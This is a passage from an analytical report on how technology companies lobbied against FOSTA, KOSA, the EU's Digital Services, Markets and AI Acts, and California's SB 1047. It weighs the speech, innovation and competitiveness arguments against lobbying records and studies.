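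Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The bill removed the protection against certain sex-trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Opponents, including Wyden and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted that some sites would delete lawful discussion of sex to be safe, and that others would stop checking posts so that nobody could accuse them of knowing about trafficking.

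The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, opposed the Senate version at first. It changed sides in November 2017, after senators narrowed the text to cover only sites that knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated trafficking. Other technology firms, such as Oracle, had already supported the legislation. The House passed FOSTA by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, with Wyden and Rand Paul voting against it.

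The amendment gave the big platforms a concession, so they would score well in a preference attainment study. But they had less to lose than small sites, which could not afford as many lawyers or moderators. They also changed sides in the same week that senators publicly questioned Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian political advertising, when appearing to oppose trafficking victims would have looked bad. By the time Congress voted, the speech argument had lost its richest advocates. Nobody can know whether their support would have changed the result, but the 95-vote margin suggests not.

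Part of the warning proved correct. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk. Federal authorities used older laws to seize Backpage before the president signed FOSTA, which weakens the claim that they needed a new law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence once. In 2023 an appeals court upheld the law, but only after reading it narrowly enough to exclude most ordinary speech about sex work.

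### The Kids Online Safety Act

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress internal research about the harm the company's products did. Her disclosures became a focusing event, which San Bernardino had not. A few months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. Its central provision was a duty of care that would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features, such as recommendations and autoplay, to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it on 30 July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, with Wyden, Paul and Mike Lee voting against.

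The bill's opponents feared censorship by different officials. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future, which had helped organise the campaign against SOPA, argued that hostile officials would call posts about gay and transgender life harmful to children. In February 2024 the sponsors stopped state attorneys general from enforcing the duty of care, and several gay rights groups dropped their opposition. In the House, some Republicans feared that a Democratic administration would use the law against conservative or anti-abortion posts. Speaker Mike Johnson cited free speech when explaining his doubts. A House committee approved a revised text in September. In December the social network X helped negotiate another version, meant to satisfy the free speech critics, but Johnson did not bring it to a vote.

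Supporters answered that the bill regulated design, not content, and that nothing in it stopped minors from searching for anything. The central question is whether the two can be separated. A platform can switch off autoplay without judging any post, but to stop its recommendations from promoting eating disorders, a person or software must decide which posts do that. A cautious company will remove some posts that help people recover.

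NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, campaigned against the bill on speech grounds. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. US disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or what its lobbyists said, so nobody can tell how much of that sum went to this bill. The industry was divided, with Microsoft, Snap and X endorsing the bill. The civil liberties groups had made the same objection to earlier laws, including ones that big companies supported, so it would be wrong to treat the objection as something the companies bought.

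The outcome depended on a few House leaders who controlled the calendar. The speech argument gave them a public reason for delay, but whether it actually motivated them is unknown. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025. That December a House subcommittee approved a version that replaced the duty of care with a requirement for reasonable policies and procedures and would preempt related state laws. No version had become law by the end of 2025.

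### The speech argument in court

A company that loses in a legislature can make the speech argument again to judges, who can block a law however popular it is. The trade group NetChoice has done this many times, and *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided by the Supreme Court on 1 July 2024, shows how the argument works. The case concerned two 2021 laws passed by Republican legislators who accused the platforms of censorship. Florida's law prohibited large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas's prohibited them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice and another trade group argued that the states were interfering with speech, because choosing which posts to show is a form of expression.

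Judges first ask whether a law regulates expression. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, thought these laws did when applied to a feed like Facebook's. She relied on a 1974 decision in which the Court struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. In her view, a platform that removes or demotes posts under its own rules likewise assembles a product from other people's speech, and it doesn't lose its rights by including nearly all posts.

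Under the more lenient of the usual tests, a state's reason for its law must be a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speakers to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

NetChoice still didn't get the judgment it wanted, because it had asked the courts to strike down both laws in full, which requires showing that a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered news feeds but mostly ignored everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back. Three of them, led by Samuel Alito, considered Kagan's comments on feeds non-binding. Kagan also left open the case of a feed that responds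 only to users' behaviour and applies none of the platform's own standards, which may matter a good deal for recommendation software.

The word "censorship" had little effect in court, since both sides used it. The companies' success depended on facts about each product and on a precedent about newspapers that most voters have never heard of. In August 2024 a federal appeals court relied on similar reasoning to block part of a California law that made companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. That requirement resembles the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act. But courts don't always accept the argument. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. It also let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while NetChoice's challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law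 was probably unconstitutional.

### Google's plan for Brussels

The European Commission published drafts of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act on 15 December 2020. The first governs how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations. The second restricts the largest companies, called gatekeepers, for instance by forbidding them to favour their own products in rankings. While the Commission, Parliament and member states were writing the laws, technology companies talked mainly about economic cost. Both acts became law in 2022, and American officials later attacked the Digital Services Act as censorship.

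An internal Google document that became public in October 2020, when the French magazine Le Point obtained it, gives an unusually direct record of the company's thinking. Reuters (2020), which saw the 18 pages, described a 60-day strategy to "remove from the Commission proposal unreasonable constraints to our business model". Google planned to ask American officials to warn that the rules threatened transatlantic relations, and to increase the pressure on Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge. It would also suggest to the Commission's competition department that the new law endangered the department's powers, and publicise the costs to consumers and businesses. Espinoza (2020), in the Financial Times, quoted the aim to "undermine the idea DSA has no cost to Europeans". SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical history by a Dutch organisation that investigates corporations, reports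 that Google aimed to "reset the political narrative".

Google did not dispute that the document was real. Its head of government affairs, Karan Bhatia, told Reuters that the company had publicly raised the same concerns that some reported proposals would stop technology firms from serving European users and businesses. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to Breton. According to *Google CEO apologizes to EU commissioner over retaliation plan* (Subramaniam, 2020), he said that the document "was never shown to me" and that he had not approved the plan.

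The document proves what some people at Google intended, and researchers seldom get such proof. It does not show that the plan worked, and the first results were poor. Google had hoped to recruit European firms such as Booking.com, which told Espinoza that the two companies' interests were "diametrically opposed". The New York Times' *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators* (2020) reported that the leak outraged many officials, who resolved to press ahead. It judged that the industry had had few major successes in Brussels by then.

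### Commissioned studies and small-business groups

On the day of the leak, Reuters also reported on a forthcoming study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that receives money from Google. The study put the cost of the new rules, which the Commission had not yet published, at about €85 billion in lost output and two million jobs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, says that Google financed the study. Its *Big Tech brings out the big guns* reports that Tommaso Valletti, formerly the Commission's chief competition economist, called the study "ridiculous".

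More studies followed, all predicting damage to innovation or growth. SOMO lists two that the consultancy Oxera wrote for Amazon and one it wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Compass Lexecon wrote one for Google. Copenhagen Economics, also working for Google, estimated that limits on personalised advertising could cost the EU between €76 billion and €106 billion a year.

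Oxera told SOMO that its conclusions were its own assessment and did not represent any company's views. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, called the suggestion that money had shaped its analysis "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". These denials may be sincere, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a company that can choose which economists to fund need not change any economist's mind. Legislators then read many honest reports from one side of an argument and few from the other. The right response is to check the calculations. Valletti's complaint about the first study is strong because it concerns the method, since the think tank was estimating the cost of a text that did not exist yet.

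Companies also funded groups that speak for small firms. Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft fund Allied for Startups. Apple is the main funder of ACT | The App Association, and former employees told Bloomberg that Apple had a dominant role in shaping its positions. Both groups denied to SOMO that sponsors decide what they say, and ACT added that a former employee had been paid to make false accusations. Just before important votes on the Digital Markets Act, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. Journalists contacted the businesses, and most did not remember signing. Google had funded the council's European work, and a lobbying firm ran it. The council answered that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website and will go on speaking for small businesses.

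Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* reports that three members of the Parliament later filed complaints about such groups against eight companies and lobbying organisations. An earlier complaint led to a disclosure of funding. According to the New Statesman, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, named Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others as funders a year after Alexandra Geese, a German member, complained with Corporate Europe Observatory's help.

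Who paid to promote the claim that small firms needed tracking-based advertising is a separate question from whether it was true. Amnesty International's *Don't let Big Tech fool you* (2022) presented a poll of small-business leaders in France and Germany. More than two-thirds felt they had no choice but to advertise with Google and Facebook, and almost eight in ten wanted stricter rules on the use of personal data for targeting. The results Amnesty stressed do not show whether these businesses would lose customers without the advertising. Economists who studied Apple's 2021 limits on tracking in iPhone apps found that online shops dependent on Facebook advertising lost revenue. This gives the companies' claim some support, although Apple's limits were not the ban that members of the Parliament had in mind.

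### The dropped ban on tracking-based advertising

Campaigners cite the absence of a ban on targeted advertising as their main proof that the lobbying worked. In October 2020 the Parliament asked the Commission to consider phasing it out and eventually banning it. Tiemo Wölken, the German member behind one proposal, told The New York Times that industry and news publishers had tried to delete his wording, and that he had saved it by a single vote. Neither the Commission's draft nor the compromise that the Parliament's lead committee reached in December 2021 contained a ban.

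Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU's push to ban surveillance ads* (2022) counted 613 lobbying encounters on the Digital Services Act in members' published logs, covering about a year. Google had 23, Facebook 16, Amazon 15 and Microsoft 12. All four were among the most frequent visitors, but together they had only 66 of the encounters, or about 11 percent. Their trade associations add a little more. The group admits that the logs are incomplete because many members don't publish their meetings.

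The meetings, advertising campaigns, commissioned studies and vote counts are real, but the claim that lobbying caused the Parliament to abandon the ban is an inference. Corporate Europe Observatory bases it on unnamed sources in the Parliament, who called lobbying the main reason. SOMO writes that policymakers gave up because they feared being labelled hostile to small business or innovation, but it names no policymaker who said so. SOMO's account of the lobbying over the two acts draws on interviews with a former campaigner at LobbyControl, a German group that works with Corporate Europe Observatory, and an unnamed policy officer at another campaign organisation. The groups' documents can also be unreliable. Silva, Vranken and Bank had to publish a correction to *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, a later article about undisclosed corporate ties, because the Commission had given them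 incomplete records.

Other explanations are plausible. Retailers and newspaper publishers lobbied against a ban for their own reasons, and publishers have influence with politicians. The Parliament was also divided from the beginning, as Wölken's one-vote margin shows. But a little persuasion can decide a close vote, so the campaigners could well be right. The evidence lacks an example of a member who favoured the ban, heard the companies' case and changed position.

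The Parliament also went further than the companies wanted. On 20 January 2022, it voted to ban advertising that uses personal data to target children or sensitive data, such as religion or sexual orientation, to target adults, according to EDRi's *The EU Parliament takes strong stance against surveillance ads* (2022). Google had opposed a ban on tracking minors, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up last-minute lobbying efforts*. Members also voted 329 to 303, with 60 abstentions, for a rule that platforms must give people who refuse tracking a fair way to use them (Fortune, 2022). The final act kept both bans but left out this rule. The companies won most of what they wanted relative to the Parliament's 2020 request, but they ended up worse off than under the law before 2022.

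The argument over researchers' access to data is better documented. The Parliament wanted to let non-profit groups, as well as academics, study how platforms rank posts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech tried to stop data access for NGOs and public scrutiny* (2022) quotes an email that Google sent after meeting a Swedish ministry, saying that the change moved "in a dangerous direction" and put users' privacy at risk. Notes of internal discussions among the member states record that Luxembourg, Spain and Lithuania also had concerns, which they may have got from Google or reached independently. The concern was reasonable, since Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through an academic. Google lost most of this argument. The final act gives researchers at non-profit bodies access to publicly available data and lets some apply for more, though platforms gained the right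 to ask regulators to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

SOMO also says the companies won two concessions in the Digital Markets Act. One is wording that lets Apple limit outside app stores on security grounds. The other is the removal of forced break-ups as a penalty, but this claim is wrong, or at least overstated, because the act still allows the Commission to impose structural remedies on a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of competition policy, had told the Parliament in October 2020, the same week Google's plan leaked, that breaking up the companies was not "the right thing to do".

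## Competitiveness arguments and the EU AI Act, 2018 to 2024

The EU aimed its two platform laws mainly at American companies that already dominated their markets. The AI Act, written in the same period, also covered an industry that European politicians still hoped to build at home. Companies warned them that strict rules would hold back European firms and leave the industry to the United States and China. This argument combined the innovation and race frames, and people in Brussels usually called it competitiveness. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gave developers of the largest AI models lighter duties than the European Parliament had wanted but heavier ones than the Commission had first proposed.

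### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI. SOMO counts 37 of its 56 experts as representatives of the technology industry, including people from Google and IBM. The Commission originally named 52 members, so the total of 56 probably includes replacements, and the figure of 37 depends on who is counted as industry.

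Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described one of its disputes in a 2019 newspaper article. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. By his account, industry members and others who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on dropping the phrase, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. This is a rare first-hand report of a private argument over framing, though it comes from the side that lost. Despite the softer wording, the AI Act that the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 prohibited several uses, including social scoring by public authorities.

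For other risky uses, the Commission used a method that the EU has applied to goods such as machinery and toys since the 1980s. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes it as a conformity assessment adapted from product safety law. A company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it. The AI requirements applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and included rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Private bodies would write technical standards to supply the details.

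SOMO traces this choice to the expert group and objects that industry often dominates the standards bodies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told SOMO that nobody had used standards for fundamental rights before. His objection is serious because an engineering standard can specify an error rate more easily than it can define unfair treatment. But SOMO's explanation of the choice is weak, because the Commission might well have used its normal method for products regardless of who sat in the group.

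### What companies and other groups wanted

Before drafting the law, the Commission published a White Paper and asked for comments between February and June 2020, receiving 1,216 responses. Three political scientists later analysed the 505 from identifiable organisations in the EU, about two-fifths of them companies or business associations. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about the dangers of AI and six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and clear liability rules. The scale ran from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

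| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Campaign and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less about AI than other groups and wanted looser rules, but on average they still called mandatory requirements important. Technology firms did not differ reliably from other firms in the rules they wanted. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The predicted score for businesses fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to about 4.1 where it was strongest.

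These answers are evidence against the idea that companies simply opposed a law. But a company gives up little by telling the Commission that human oversight matters. The questions did not settle which systems would need oversight or who would pay for it, and companies later fought hardest over those points. The respondents were also self-selected, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Some respondents' written comments were closer to the later lobbying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, warned that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation".

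### The 31 billion euro claim

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank funded by the technology industry, claimed that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent, according to SOMO.

The Center took its cost figures from a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had done with two consultancies for the Commission. The study estimated that meeting every requirement would add about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system. The CEPS researchers replied in September 2021 that the Center had misread them. Their figure covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be between 5 and 15 percent of all AI. It also assumed that a company did none of the required work, whereas many firms already test their products and keep records.

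If it would cost €31 billion for every system to comply, the first correction lowers that to about €3 billion when only a tenth have to. The second correction would reduce it further. A 17 percent rise in the cost of some products also does not mean a 17 percent fall in investment, since a company may raise its prices, accept a lower profit or go ahead regardless.

The Center had a better argument about small firms. The CEPS study estimated that setting up a quality management system, which the Act requires of companies that sell high-risk AI, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. A start-up cannot spread that cost over many products as a large company can. The researchers answered that firms in regulated fields such as medical devices usually have such a system already, but that does not help a new firm making recruitment software.

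### What the GDPR did to apps and investment

By 2021, economists had begun to measure the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, though nobody could yet measure those of the AI Act. Companies had predicted that the GDPR, like the AI Act, would hurt innovation.

Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps, they calculated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. Google also raised its own technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may explain part of the fall.

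Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology firms before and after the GDPR took effect. In the first version of their study, which covered only the first few months after the change, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6 percent. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison exaggerates Europe's loss, because the same money counts as both a European fall and an American rise.

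Both studies support the innovation frame far better than the €31 billion figure does, because they measure what a law did instead of predicting what it would cost. They leave out what Europeans gained in privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The GDPR is also an imperfect guide to the AI Act, because it applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the Act's strictest requirements apply to a small share of AI systems.

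### Rules for general-purpose models

The proposal classified AI by its intended use, as the White Paper had. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) argues that the proposal was already out of date when it appeared, because the White Paper had considered only one type of automated system. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate, summarise and write job advertisements. Because it had no single intended use, the test for high risk did not clearly show whether it qualified, and the institutions tried several solutions.

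| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None of its own |
| June 2022 | French draft in the Council | Must meet some high-risk requirements, unless the provider rules out all high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | High-risk requirements apply later, in a form the Commission will decide |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models", including risk reduction, data checks and documentation |
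| December 2023 | Final agreement | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, and further duties for the most powerful |

The Council represents the governments of the member states, which take turns chairing it. France chaired it in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic in the second.

Companies made the competitiveness argument in private from the start. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, cites an email that Microsoft sent to the Commission five days after the Commission proposed the Act. In it, Microsoft warned that light regulation and growing investment in China threatened Europe's position in the global race.

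Google added a more practical argument. At a meeting with the Commission in June 2022, it accepted duties to keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on its models, but opposed putting most of the burden on developers. In a paper it sent in July, Google said that developers of general-purpose systems would find requirements such as human oversight hard or even impossible to meet. It was right about oversight, since a developer can't supervise what thousands of customers do with its model. Its argument is weaker for data quality, because customers can't check training data that only the developer holds.

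Industry groups in several countries sent similar objections, and in October the US government told the EU that some developers might be unable to comply. By then, the Czech chair had already postponed the detailed requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes the delay to a "lobby blitz". But some of the companies' letters came after the first postponement, so those letters could only have helped to keep it in place.

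ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council agreed its position. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Parliament had not yet settled its own text, and ChatGPT, a product voters had heard of, gave it a reason to go further than the Council.

### OpenAI in Brussels and Washington

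OpenAI was lobbying on the Act by June 2022, when three of its employees met Commission officials. According to the official note, they worried that the law would treat every general-purpose system as high-risk. Perrigo (2023) obtained the records through freedom of information requests and published them in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared overregulation that could affect innovation, but that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

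OpenAI did so in September, in a seven-page white paper. It wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it for high-risk purposes, and described its precautions against misuse. The paper contained four main requests.

The French draft of the AI Act exempted providers from the high-risk requirements if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that a company could keep the exemption by never looking for misuse. It proposed exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps to prevent it. OpenAI said it already did these things, so it stood to benefit, but it had found a real flaw in the draft.

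OpenAI also asked the Parliament to drop a clause that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text people could mistake for human writing. The company thought a duty to label such content was enough. Its other two requests were to let providers make safety updates without a new assessment, and to narrow the high-risk categories in employment and education. It wrote that an AI system that chose whom to hire should count as high-risk, but one that helped someone draft a job description should not.

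OpenAI did fairly well. The Parliament dropped the clause on human-like text. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported in April that Parliament's negotiators had also deleted an entry that listed general-purpose systems as high-risk. The final Act exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The company got less of what it wanted on updates, because the Act exempts only changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. Legislators dropped the exemption in the French draft entirely, along with OpenAI's proposed fix.

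Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That is true of OpenAI's larger requests, but Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, and the member states had written a similar exemption for minor uses into their own position. The records show that OpenAI's requests came before the changes, but not that officials made the changes because of them.

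In public, OpenAI was arguing for regulation on safety grounds. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models became more powerful. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he proposed licensing and testing requirements before companies release models. He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful systems.

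Eight days later, Altman criticised the EU's draft in London, saying OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). By the end of the week Altman had written that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* also quotes him saying the draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back".

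OpenAI said that policymakers asked for its views in 2022 and that it commented on the draft at the time. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. OpenAI also said it had supported the separate category for foundation models, which the Parliament adopted on 14 June.

Part of the charge of hypocrisy can be answered because the white paper dealt with GPT-3, a model from 2020, while Altman proposed licences for the most powerful systems and told senators that smaller companies should not need them. It is consistent to want strict control of a future model and light control of an old one. But OpenAI also objected in the white paper to a rule that might cover "all our general purpose AI systems", which would include the powerful ones. Altman's remarks in London are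 harder to explain, because he called the EU draft excessive a week after proposing something stricter. A licence lets a government stop a release, while the Parliament's text mostly required companies to assess risks and document their work. He may have treated the two differently because no legislature was about to pass the licensing idea, while the EU draft was nearly law. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted of its precautions but objected when anyone tried to make them compulsory.

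### The letter, Mistral and the three governments

The Parliament's position went further than companies wanted. Within weeks, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed an open letter against it. They warned that developers of foundation models would face disproportionate costs and legal risks, innovative companies would move abroad and investors would leave. Most signatories ran companies that used AI but did not develop large models, so they had less to lose from the rules for developers than OpenAI or Google. They did not estimate how many companies would move.

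Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped to organise the letter. He had supported AI regulation in office. He had since become a shareholder of Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023 to build large models, and worked on its public affairs. In October he said that the Act could "kill our company". Mistral published many of its models for anyone to download, and it wanted legislators to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, took the same position. Wang cites research by the campaign group LobbyControl, which counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and members of the German government between June and November 2023.

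American companies were meanwhile becoming more flexible. In October Microsoft suggested stricter duties only for "advanced" models, which legislators could identify by the amount of computing used to train them. It accepted duties to document models but opposed a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. Google still resisted dividing models into tiers.

The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, was working on such tiers when France, Germany and Italy objected at a meeting on 9 November. Later that month the three governments circulated a paper in which they cited Europe's need to compete and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, with no penalties at first. *Comparative Global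 AI Regulation* (2024) describes how President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied on behalf of open-source developers such as Mistral.

Negotiators had little time because the Parliament would dissolve for elections in June 2024. They reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. The final text requires every developer of a general-purpose model to respect copyright and publish a summary of the model's training content (*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, 2024). Developers must also provide technical documentation and instructions, unless they release the model as free and open-source software.

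Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the models are open-source. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. GPT-4 exceeded this threshold.

The Act's duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SOMO is therefore wrong to write that the three governments' version, self-regulation through codes of conduct, "prevailed" in December. Codes survived as a way for developers to show that they comply. The governments did get a smaller set of duties than the Parliament had wanted, and Mistral got an exemption for open models. The summary of training data stayed in, although Microsoft and Meta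 had both opposed it.

Whether developers won also depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. They gained a good deal relative to the Parliament's text but lost relative to the 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT is the most likely reason those rules were added.

### Whether European start-ups changed the law

Wang examined why legislators who had resisted American companies until June 2023 gave way by December, testing several explanations against successive drafts, lobbying records, company papers and press reports. Wang concludes that the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha succeeded because they had privileged access to their own governments and because officials found them more credible than large foreign companies. Their governments then made the argument in Brussels. Wang rejects the explanation that the start-ups had a better message,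 since Mistral and Google both warned, in public and in private, that strict rules would damage European competitiveness.

This would be an important finding because it would mean that the same frame worked or failed depending on who used it. The timing fits, since Mistral did not exist until April 2023, German ministers discussed Aleph Alpha's arguments, and the French and German governments then adopted a position very close to the one both companies held. A French minister would also, understandably, listen differently to a French firm.

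The evidence for each step is weaker. Wang has no internal document showing that a minister changed position after hearing from either company, and acknowledges that missing records weaken the causal links. Much of the material on the start-ups comes from journalists and from campaign groups that opposed them. The claim of privileged access rests partly on the scarcity of public records of American companies lobbying national governments. This is weak evidence because governments often keep no public record, and Altman did meet both Macron and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in May 2023.

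Some details in the thesis are wrong, and one error affects its argument. Wang dates OpenAI's white paper to May 2023, but officials received it eight months earlier, as the Council was softening its draft. The wrong date makes the paper look like a late and unsuccessful protest, which favors the thesis's claim that American companies failed. However, the postponement in 2022 and the deletions in the Parliament's draft suggest that those companies had some success before Mistral was active.

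Wang also describes the threshold in operations per second, when it is a total number of operations, and treats it as high enough to spare nearly every model. That was roughly true in 2023, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The Commission's compromise in November 2023 had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the last round of talks made the law stricter on this point.

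The governments may also have had their own reasons. France had been trying to build a national AI industry for years, and some German ministers were sceptical of technology regulation before Aleph Alpha met them. Two days after the deal, Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. If he already believed this, Mistral would not have had to do much to persuade him, though the company gave him an example to cite.

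The example became less convincing in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Some members of the Parliament complained that Mistral, which they had heard described as Europe's alternative to the American giants, had been negotiating with one of them. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, but those duties were milder than the ones O had warned about, so his warning that the Act could kill Mistral has not been properly tested.

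## California's SB 1047, 2024

In February 2024, two months after negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. California's legislature passed it at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents used the innovation and race frames that companies had used in Brussels, but they also made specific claims about the bill's contents. Readers can check those claims because the successive drafts are public and most of the letters about the bill are dated.

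### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The calculation threshold was ten times the EU's, and no publicly released model had reached it by July 2024. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million.

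Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

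If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not require a licence, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed licences to the US Senate a year earlier.

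### The case against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, set out the opponents' case in a letter to Wiener. The firm argued that regulators normally step in when a product reaches customers, whereas this bill would apply even to developers who never sold anything. It said that building weapons of mass destruction and hacking infrastructure were already crimes, and that Chinese companies were catching up, which made this "the worst time" to add unproven burdens. It said start-ups would have to pay outside lawyers for work that large companies could give to in-house lawyers. It also argued that the US Constitution forbids states from burdening national commerce for little local benefit.

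Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised an open letter against the bill. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) lists Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with those models. OpenAI told Wiener on 21 August that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California.

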